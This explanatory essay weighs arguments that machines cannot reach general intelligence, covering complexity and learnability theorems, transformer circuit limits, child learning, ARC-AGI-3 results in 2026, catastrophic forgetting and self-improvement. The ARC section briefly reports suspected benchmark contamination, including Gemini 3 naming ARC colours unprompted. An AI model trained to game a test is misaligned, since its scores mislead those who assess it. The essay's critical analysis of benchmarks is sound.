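Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith base their case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) on the mathematics of complex systems. They argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, let alone a person, and compare hopes of doing so to hopes of building a perpetual motion machine.

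A complex system, in their sense, draws energy from outside, exchanges parts with its surroundings and contains elements whose roles change over time. It is also chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start become large ones later. A brain is one example and the weather is another. Simon sets out two arguments from this idea. The first is about coping with the world:

1. Some complex systems defeat computational modelling, in that no model predicts them reliably enough for the purpose at hand.
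2. People cope.
3. If brains are computers, people cope if and only if they model some of those systems that well.
4. So brains are not computers.

The other is about copying the brain:

1. Some complex systems defeat computational modelling.
2. Brains are among them.
3. If nobody can model a brain that well, no computer can emulate it faithfully enough for whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain as software.
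4. If no computer can emulate a brain that faithfully, brains are not computers.
5. So brains are not computers.

The premise they share is partly right. Weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now, and faster computers would extend their range only a little. But it doesn't follow that a chaotic system does something a computer can't. For example, a very simple program can repeatedly replace a number x with 4x(1 − x). If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about 20 steps the two runs no longer resemble each other. Simon makes a similar point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Generally, the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it, which a computer can do.

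Simon grants the shared premise anyway and objects to how the coping argument uses the word "cope". If it means doing as well as someone who could predict complex systems, people don't cope. They pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion because they can't predict the weather, most investors fail to beat the market, and we "accidentally alienate friends and unwittingly elect con-men". If coping means only getting by as people do, a computer doesn't need perfect predictions either, because it can use rules of thumb and rough statistics, which will often be enough.

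Simon argues that the emulation argument rests on a confusion between copying one particular brain and making something of the same type. A computer can simulate a realistic hurricane, even though no forecaster can say which houses next month's hurricane will hit. Likewise, a program that could not predict all of Simon's choices might still have human-level intelligence, since other people can't predict them all either. He compares such a program to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that forced every beat onto a rigid grid. It couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing, but hip-hop producers still made music with it.

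Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without giving a mathematical proof. They review the known types of model, find that none fits, and conclude that none ever will, but their review supports only a claim about current methods. A textbook on complex systems that they cite states that such systems *are* algorithmic. Rapaport also questions their standard of success for self-driving cars, which is the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough for most purposes.

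The history of LLMs since 2022 counts against another step in the book's version of the argument, the claim that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. Developers made LLMs by training networks to predict text, not by writing equations for a brain. Some of these systems can hold long conversations, although the book has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. Landgrebe and Smith later replied to critics in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that language models know nothing and merely compute the likeliest sequence of symbols. That may be true, but it doesn't address their book's definition of general intelligence, which is based partly on coping with the world's problems about as adequately as people do and doesn't mention understanding.

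### Denning's ladder of learning machines

Peter Denning, whose book on computation and intelligence Sandle reviewed, made a less mathematical case with his fellow computer scientist Ted Lewis. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) ranks machines by what they can learn. Level 0 is plain automation, such as a thermostat. Level 1 systems follow rules that experts supply, level 2 systems learn from labelled examples, and level 3 systems improve without a trainer, for instance by playing against themselves. At level 4, intelligence is supposed to emerge from many interacting agents. Level 5 machines would be creative without human help, and level 6 machines would think, understand and be conscious. The argument is roughly this:

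1. Each level can learn functions that the levels below it cannot.
2. No machine works at level 5 or 6.
3. General intelligence depends on social communities and on interaction in language, so software working on its own will not produce it.
4. So human intelligence is not computable.

The conclusion is much stronger than the premises. In the exact sense the term has had since 1936, a problem is "not computable" if no program can produce the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Premise 2 describes what engineers had built by 2019. It is also out of date, since Claude Fable 5.2 has solved open problems in physics, which is at least a candidate for level 5. Premise 3 could be true without making anything uncomputable. If people become intelligent by talking to one another, then a machine would presumably have to talk to people too, and LLMs learn from what people have written and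 talk to them all day.

But the ladder itself suggests that a real limit at one level can be overcome at the next. Builders of rule-based systems got stuck at level 1 because experts seemed to know things that they could not put into rules. Engineers got past this at level 2 by letting networks learn from examples. The article does not show that the step from level 4 to level 5 is different in kind.

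### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more rigorous attempt. They grant that the mind is a computation and ask whether anyone could find the right program. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Unlike any real engineer, she has data free of errors and bias and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

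Each item in her data pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The pairs come from a probability distribution D. Both s and b are strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of a situation. For each situation, some set B_s of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

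The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some power of 1/n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of them human-like, and situations are 100 digits long. Random picking succeeds 1% of the time. With a margin of 1/n², which is 0.01 percentage points here, A would need to succeed 1.01% of the time. Ingenia only has to find such a program with a probability that isn't negligible.

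The theorem is that no efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, solves this problem. The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the data are strings labeled 0 or 1. The solver knows that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved this problem NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving it would yield efficient methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

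Now suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, running the method several times, and testing the resulting programs on fresh data. If the best one clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If none did, there is almost certainly no such program. So an efficient learning method would solve a problem that has no efficient solution, and the method can't exist. As an argument about AI, this becomes:

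1. An efficient method for Ingenia's problem would efficiently solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
2. Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution.
3. So Ingenia's problem has no efficient solution.
4. Building human-like AI from human data in the real world is at least as hard as Ingenia's problem.
5. So nobody can do it efficiently.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but behaves quite differently from people in a vast number of situations. They think their argument also rules out building the mind piece by piece, because an efficient way to make the pieces and join them would be an efficient way to make the whole.

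Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the error to a change in what D stands for. Van Rooij and her colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that an efficient program could generate. Ingenia's method has to work on human data, yet the proof also requires it to work on labels from other sources, such as a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method could learn well from human data and be useless on those labels, so premise 1 fails. If her method did have to work on every distribution, the theorem would be true but would no longer be about human-like AI. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method efficiently learns everything.

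Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. If the proof were sound, it would then follow that machines can't feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

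Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and nobody would ever write most strings of letters. A learner with suitable built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, can exploit such regularities. Neural networks for images, for example, are built on the assumption that a pattern useful in one corner of a picture may be useful in another. Children presumably have helpful biases too, since they learn to behave like people from far less data than Ingenia has. Van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that evolution supplied most of children's biases, but then the difficulty depends on what the learner starts with, and a proof has to take that into account.

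People with pen and paper can follow any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so perhaps human behaviour does contain unlearnable parts, which might rescue the argument. Guerzhoy replies that this would have to be shown for cases that matter. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, nobody can learn to predict the result without the key, but failing to predict it doesn't make a machine less human-like. People also write down intermediate steps when they follow a long procedure, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from.

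*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that if a system's score is averaged over tasks, and an opponent can choose how often each task comes up, the lowest possible average is the system's score on its worst task. Suppose a system scores 95% on translation and 5% on juggling. Its average is 50% if both tasks are equally common, but an opponent can lower it to 5% by asking only for juggling. Most people would also do badly if every task were juggling. So a claim that a system is generally intelligent, or that it can't be, has to specify which tasks count and how common they are.

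The Ingenia theorem sets a low bar, only slightly better than chance, which also makes its application to current systems hard to believe. A random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply to a question. LLMs give sensible replies to a great many questions, so in ordinary conversation they beat chance by an enormous margin. Van Rooij and her colleagues would say that rigorous tests reveal differences from people, and tests often do, but a system can differ from people and still do better than chance. None of this proves that machine learning *will* produce a human-like mind, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it will.

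### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some narrower classes of machine have proven limits. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks in which each layer updates the numbers for every token by drawing on other tokens. A layer handles all the tokens at the same time, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input. In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that must answer in a single pass and stores its numbers with limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

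A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of every length. The circuits are built from simple gates, including one kind that outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow no faster than some power of the input's length. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort, but they probably can't do some tasks in which every step depends on the one before.

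Keeping track of shuffled cups is an example. Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and somebody swaps them two at a time:

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Positions 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| Positions 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

The task is to give the last row from the list of swaps alone. With four cups, circuits of fixed depth can do this for a list of any length. With five, a result that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that they can do it only if TC⁰ is equal to a class called NC¹. The limit on transformers is proved, but the claim that the five-cup task lies beyond it depends on NC¹ being larger than TC⁰, which most specialists believe but no one has proved.

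A circuit can take a shortcut by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, though it needs more layers as the list grows. A thousand swaps take about 10 rounds and a million about 20. A transformer with a hundred layers might therefore handle any list that fits into its context window, if training happened to find the method. Other problems, such as working out what an arbitrary program will output after a given number of steps, appear to have no such shortcut, and a single pass would run out of layers much sooner.

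Writing out the rows of the table removes the difficulty. Once a model has written "B C A D E", it only has to read that row and the next instruction, exchange two letters, and write the result. The model makes another pass for each new token, so the amount of sequential calculation grows with the length of the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a second paper that an idealised transformer can follow the cups through a list of any length if it may write a number of steps proportional to the list's length. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of solving a problem efficiently.

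These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume a context window large enough to hold all the steps. Even so, the same kind of network can exceed the TC⁰ limit if a program lets it keep writing, because the theorem applies to a single pass and a chain of thought uses many.

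## Learning from few examples and learning over a lifetime

The theorems about transformers don't establish how much experience a network needs to find suitable weights, and many people who see a difference in kind think it lies in the amount needed. They point out that a child learns from far less experience than an LLM does. They also note that people keep learning all their lives, while a model's weights stay fixed after its release. Both observations are broadly true of the models on sale in December 2026. The dispute is over whether these differences reflect something machines lack or only how companies currently build and sell them.

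### How much a child hears

A learner's sample efficiency is how little experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. Recordings from American homes suggest that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. At the highest rate, a child would need 1.6 million years to hear as many words as Llama 3.1's training text contains.

That comparison is a little unfair, because much of the LLM's training text teaches things that no 13-year-old knows, such as tax law in several languages. A fairer test is to train a network on about as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in a competition called the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round that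 adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-BERT, a winner in 2024, passed on about 86% of the pairs after training on 100 million words, while individual people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time. On EWoK, which tests elementary knowledge about objects, space and people, it scored only about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. So a network can learn most of English grammar from as many words as a child hears, but it learns very little about the things those words describe.

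In 2025 many entrants arranged the text from easy to hard, roughly as parents do, but this helped less than changing the network's architecture or its training objective. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the model that won the smaller track on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and its designers changed which words they hid as training went on.

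The rules generously let entrants run through the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like. A good score doesn't show that a model learned as children do. The 2026 tests, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), therefore check whether the words to which a model assigns low probability are the ones that slow human readers down, and whether it acquires words in roughly the order children do.

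### What word counts leave out

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that counting words ignores most of what a child takes in. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. That comes to about 115 trillion bytes. Llama 3.1's training text is 60 trillion bytes, at about four bytes a token, so by this count the child has had more data than the LLM.

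Bytes are a poor measure, though. A kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next, so most of the bytes are repeated. Children born blind receive no visual data and still learn to talk, sometimes after a slower start. Sight therefore can't be what makes language learning so quick, although it probably helps children learn what words refer to.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much a neural network could learn from sight and speech together. They trained it on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When they gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had learned to connect some words with things from a small part of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of language.

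Others reply that evolution did the child's pre-training. This must be partly right, since a kitten raised in the same house never learns to talk. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it holds less than a gigabyte, while Llama 3.1's weights take up about 800 gigabytes. Evolution can't have supplied knowledge on that scale, though a gigabyte has room for a body plan, some instincts and a very good way of learning.

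The comparison with the genome suggests that the child has a better learning method than the LLM, not just a longer education. But it also suggests that the inherited part of this method would fit into a smaller file than many films do, and nobody has given a reason why engineers could never find something as good.

### Children as experimenters

Alison Gopnik distinguishes children from LLMs more by how they get their data than by how much they get. She regards LLMs as cultural technologies, like writing and libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. Children also learn from other people, but they find out a great deal by trying things.

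In an experiment that Gopnik and Emily Liquin published in 2022, players decided which blocks to put on a machine. Some blocks won stars and others lost them, according to a rule the players had to discover. Adults who lost stars tended to avoid similar blocks, so they never found out that some of those blocks were safe. Young children kept trying, lost more stars and learned the rule better. Gopnik thinks that humans have a long childhood partly so that children can explore in this way while their parents bear the consequences of their mistakes.

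In 2023 Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy compared children with LLMs. They asked how to draw a circle without a pair of compasses and offered a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. Most texts associate the ruler with compasses, but only the teapot works. Children mostly chose the teapot, and several of the models chose it less often. This fits Gopnik's view, but the study tested only models available in 2023.

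Her argument is less persuasive now that LLM agents can run their own experiments instead of only continuing text. The latest version of Chollet's ARC-AGI test measures whether they do so as efficiently as a person.

### From puzzles to games without rules

Chollet published the first version of the ARC puzzles in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the second grid is a copy of the first with every area inside a green outline filled in yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old ones doesn't help much.

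According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of the 2020 ARC competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best score in 2024 was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The best competition entry that year solved 24% of them, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

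ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. Later levels combine things the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out numbers, letters and familiar symbols, so that a player needs little beyond a basic grasp of objects, geometry and physics.

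The score depends on how many actions the player takes, and wasted experiments count. For each level an agent completes, it scores

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions it took and h is a human baseline. An agent that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels weigh more, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on three levels, takes twice as long on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

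To set the baseline, the Foundation paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. "Humans can solve 100% of the games" is therefore true in the sense that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. The baseline is the middle performance among people who completed a level, which leaves out those who got stuck, so the average participant would score well below 100%.

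### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

At launch, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Later that spring, the Foundation examined 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and found that they repeatedly made the same kinds of reasoning error. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that both still scored below 1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

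OpenAI found Sol's score puzzling because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks of points and lines. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when staff enabled two settings in the harness. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, shortened the history when it grew too long. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

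In September the ARC Prize Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. The Foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other, which it calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and also uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline overall and took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the pieces.

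The Foundation released its next results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, again with an adapter, became the first model to score 100%.

| When | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
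| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those figures come from different tests (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months, is still very large.

### What the harness adds

Remembering earlier thoughts raised Astra's score more than thinking longer before each move. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every level from medium upwards, and Constantin adds that it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none.

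The Foundation had good reason to worry about harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some around three of the public games, then tried them on other games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that the harness contained its designers' ideas about particular games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 99% from Claude models by having them write each game's mechanics as a program and test it against what they had seen. This harness is more general, but it still gives the model a method for solving the problem. The researchers also used the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and they used a stronger model to rerun the games that had gone badly, keeping the higher score.

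Keeping a model's own reasoning is different because it adds no ideas about the games. A human tester also remembers what she was thinking one move ago, and nobody counts that as outside help. If the Foundation wiped her memory after every move and let her read only her notes, she would play worse, but we wouldn't conclude that she was a poor learner. The adapter result is therefore more relevant for comparing models with people. The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, and its results show that a model that takes good notes can manage without its earlier reasoning, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it scored 81.2%.

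In March, the leading LLMs couldn't learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people, but in September the best agent could. Better training and a better memory removed the gap, so the architecture of LLMs was not the cause of the scores of under 1%.

### What the score leaves out

Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers received at most $140 a session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and tried about nine games each, so a person cost around $20 a game. The price is already falling. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56% on a separate set of private games. Entries to that competition must run offline on a single graphics chip and finish within nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

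Actions count toward the score but thinking doesn't, so a model can write a simulation of the game and try thousands of moves in it without losing a point. People can imagine moves too, but not thousands in eight minutes, the median time for a successful human attempt.

The most serious omission is prior training, because the count begins with the first move. A developer could have trained a model beforehand on many home-made games of the same type. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with the older puzzles, by accident or design. In one test, Gemini 3 received grids of numbers and referred to them by the colours that ARC uses, although the instructions did not mention ARC or its colour code.

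Some researchers remove this advantage by starting with an untrained network. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, trains on one puzzle at a time with no pre-training or outside data, and solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's account of the 2025 paper awards. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

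These networks show that generalising from a handful of examples doesn't require pretraining on internet text. They still score far below the competition's winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, which scored 91.25%. Frieder's rival entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), used an open LLM with 176 billion weights and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. A person who does well on the same puzzles has had a childhood of preparation, so it isn't obvious which of these systems makes the fair comparison.

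Gopnik could also rightly object that the games are more orderly than a child's surroundings. Nothing moves until the player acts, every level has a solution, and the standard instructions tell the model that its goal is to win. A child playing with a saucepan has no levels to complete and decides for herself what is worth finding out. ARC-AGI-3 shows that an agent can explore efficiently when there is something to win, but it doesn't test whether the agent can choose what to explore.

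### Why networks forget

Playing the games did not change Astra's weights. A human tester who came back a year later might have forgotten every level and still play slightly better than before. Continuing to train a model while it works could address this, but it leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new loses much of what it had learned before.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, then trained it on adding 2. By the time it had learned the new sums, it could no longer do the old ones. Children don't normally forget how to add 1 when they learn to add 2.

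A network with only two weights can show why learning a new task may undo an old one. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), which the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 provide. Task B requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on B alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ doesn't affect the output for that input. The network now gets B right, but its output for A has gone from 2 to 4. The weights 3 and −1 would have handled both tasks, but training didn't lead to them because it included no examples from A.

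One cure is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Another, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2017, makes important weights harder to change. They trained a network on task B by lowering

loss on B + λ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the value of a weight after task A, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much A depends on it, and λ sets how strongly the network should hold on to the past. Too high a value and it can't learn B.

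The brain may use a version of the first solution. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex over days or years. The cortex can then learn from new and old experiences together, in small steps.

Replay works for LLMs as well. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training existing models on new text, with a small share of the old text mixed in. These models performed as well as models trained from scratch on all the text, and training them took much less computing power. Forgetting is therefore manageable for a developer who has the old data and a large amount of new data. But it is still hard for LLMs to learn a little at a time, from one conversation or one day's work, as people usually do.

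People forget more thoroughly than the contrast suggests. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested adults who had lived in Korea until French families adopted them between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees were no better than native French speakers at telling Korean sentences from sentences in other foreign languages, and brain scans showed no special response to Korean. French had replaced a language they no longer used. Still, they did not lose the ability to walk or count when they learned French, whereas a careless round of training can damage a network's unrelated skills.

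### Memory outside the weights

In practice, developers mostly leave the weights unchanged and put new information in the model's context. In-context learning is fast, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, and it can't damage older skills, because it changes nothing permanently. But space is limited, and a window of 1 million tokens holds only as many words as a child hears in six weeks to four and a half months. Compaction makes room for more by discarding details, but it isn't always clear in advance which details will matter.

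Written memory lasts longer than a context window. In Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-3, each agent tested a guess about the rules with a short burst of actions, then saved the result in files. The files held confirmed rules, guesses it had ruled out, and small programs it could reuse. The model's weights were not trained on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics chip. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of design, inference and training choices, so we can't tell from it how much the notes contributed.

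Alexis Fox and colleagues, who Faisal says won first place among the 2026 research papers, took the idea further. Their agent keeps a complete history of what it saw and did, which is a better record than any person has, and searches it with code, so nobody has to decide beforehand what to write down.

Keeping a folder of notes may not be the same as learning. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new conscious memories. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while looking at his hand in a mirror, which is awkward at first. He improved over three days, though each day he believed he had never done it before. An agent with a notebook is in the opposite position, because it has a perfect record of its practice but its network is no more practised than before.

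This hardly matters for some work. A reusable program is a kind of skill, and a bookkeeping agent that saves one never has to relearn the procedure. It matters more when the skill is hard to put into words or code. An editor who has worked with one novelist for ten years has a feeling for the novelist's sentences that the editor couldn't convey in a memo. An agent could reread all ten years of drafts before every job, if they fit in its context window, but it would be starting from the beginning each time.

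### Changing the weights in use

Some systems do change their weights while working, including the best entries in the 2024 ARC competition, which used test-time training. Given a new puzzle, such a program makes many variants of its few examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trains the network on them before answering. It usually discards the changes before the next puzzle, so it doesn't accumulate what it learns.

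Lasting changes are harder. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues tried to teach a language model new facts without harming its older knowledge. They compared three methods that taught the new facts equally well, and measured how far the model's score on a set of older general-knowledge questions fell:

| Method | Fall in score on older questions |
|---|---|
| Adjusting all the weights | 89% |
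| Adjusting a small add-on set of weights (LoRA) | 71% |
| Adjusting only the memory slots that the new facts use most | 11% |

The successful method depends on a layer with a very large number of memory slots, and each input uses only a few of them. New facts can then go into slots rarely used for old knowledge. The experiment covered a small model and a modest number of facts, far less than a person learns over years in a profession. But the reduction in forgetting from 89% to 11% suggests that catastrophic forgetting is a fault in particular designs and training methods rather than a property of neural networks in general. The brain is also a neural network, and it mostly avoids the problem.

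Companies also have commercial reasons to keep weights fixed. One set of weights serves millions of customers, so a model that learned from each of them might repeat one firm's secrets to another. A separate model for every customer would avoid this but cost more to store and run. In either case, safety test results might no longer hold once the weights changed. These reasons would remain even if forgetting were solved, and they have nothing to do with what a machine is able to learn.

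## Self-improvement in people and in machines

"Self-improvement" can mean at least four things, which is why conflicting claims about it can both sound plausible. A model that kept learning on the job would get better at it, but many people mean more than that. Some say only people improve themselves, because a machine gets better only when engineers make it better. Others say only a machine could ever redesign itself, because a program can read and rewrite its own code and nobody can do that to a brain.

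| Improvement | In a person | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A better answer now | Rereading a letter and fixing a mistake | Running a program, seeing it fail and correcting it |
| A gain that lasts | Practising the piano | Training on solutions that passed a check |
| A better way of learning | Discovering that self-testing works better than rereading | Learning to write notes that are worth training on |
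| A redesign of the learner | Hardly anything so far | Rewriting the harness or designing the next model |

In recursive self-improvement, each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. A lasting gain isn't enough. For example, someone who practises the piano every day for forty years gets better at playing, but not necessarily at practising.

### How far people improve themselves

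People can improve an answer by thinking again, but only modestly. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from somebody else. A second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much, presumably because people had partly forgotten the first.

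Practice produces larger gains, but they can be very narrow. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student, S.F., who practised repeating strings of random digits. At first he managed about seven, which is normal. After more than 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he managed 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became a near-record time for the mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat about six.

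Companies that sell brain-training games promise a general improvement that S.F. didn't get. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues had 11,430 people play such games for six weeks. The players improved at every game, but the researchers found no evidence that the gains carried over to other mental tests, even closely related ones.

School seems to do better. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by between one and five points, on a scale where the average is 100. Clever children may stay in school longer, so they had to allow for that. Studies that took account of an earlier test score gave about 1.2 points a year. Studies of laws that made children stay in school longer gave about 2.1, and comparisons of children born just before and just after the cut-off date for a school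 year gave about 5.2. The benefit lasted into old age, though we don't know whether schooling raises ability in general or only a set of particular skills.

People also learn how to learn. In an experiment Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, students either read a passage twice or read it once and then tried to recall it. After five minutes, those who had read it twice remembered more (81% against 75%), but after a week, those who had tested themselves did (56% against 42%). A student who learns this can use self-testing in any subject. But few students would discover it alone, because rereading feels more effective at the time.

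The greatest human improvements have come from groups. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave young children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the last stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours. The children copied and instructed one another, and shared the stickers they won. On a larger scale, the same habits allow an ordinary 17-year-old to use calculus, which Archimedes didn't have, although their brains are much the same.

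Nobody has redesigned the human brain. Learning to read changes some of its connections, but the changes follow rules that the reader inherited and can't edit. In theory, parents could choose among embryos by their genes. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for IQ out of ten would raise expected IQ by about 2.5 points. Even then, the gain would go to the child rather than the parent who made the choice.

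### When a model corrects or trains itself

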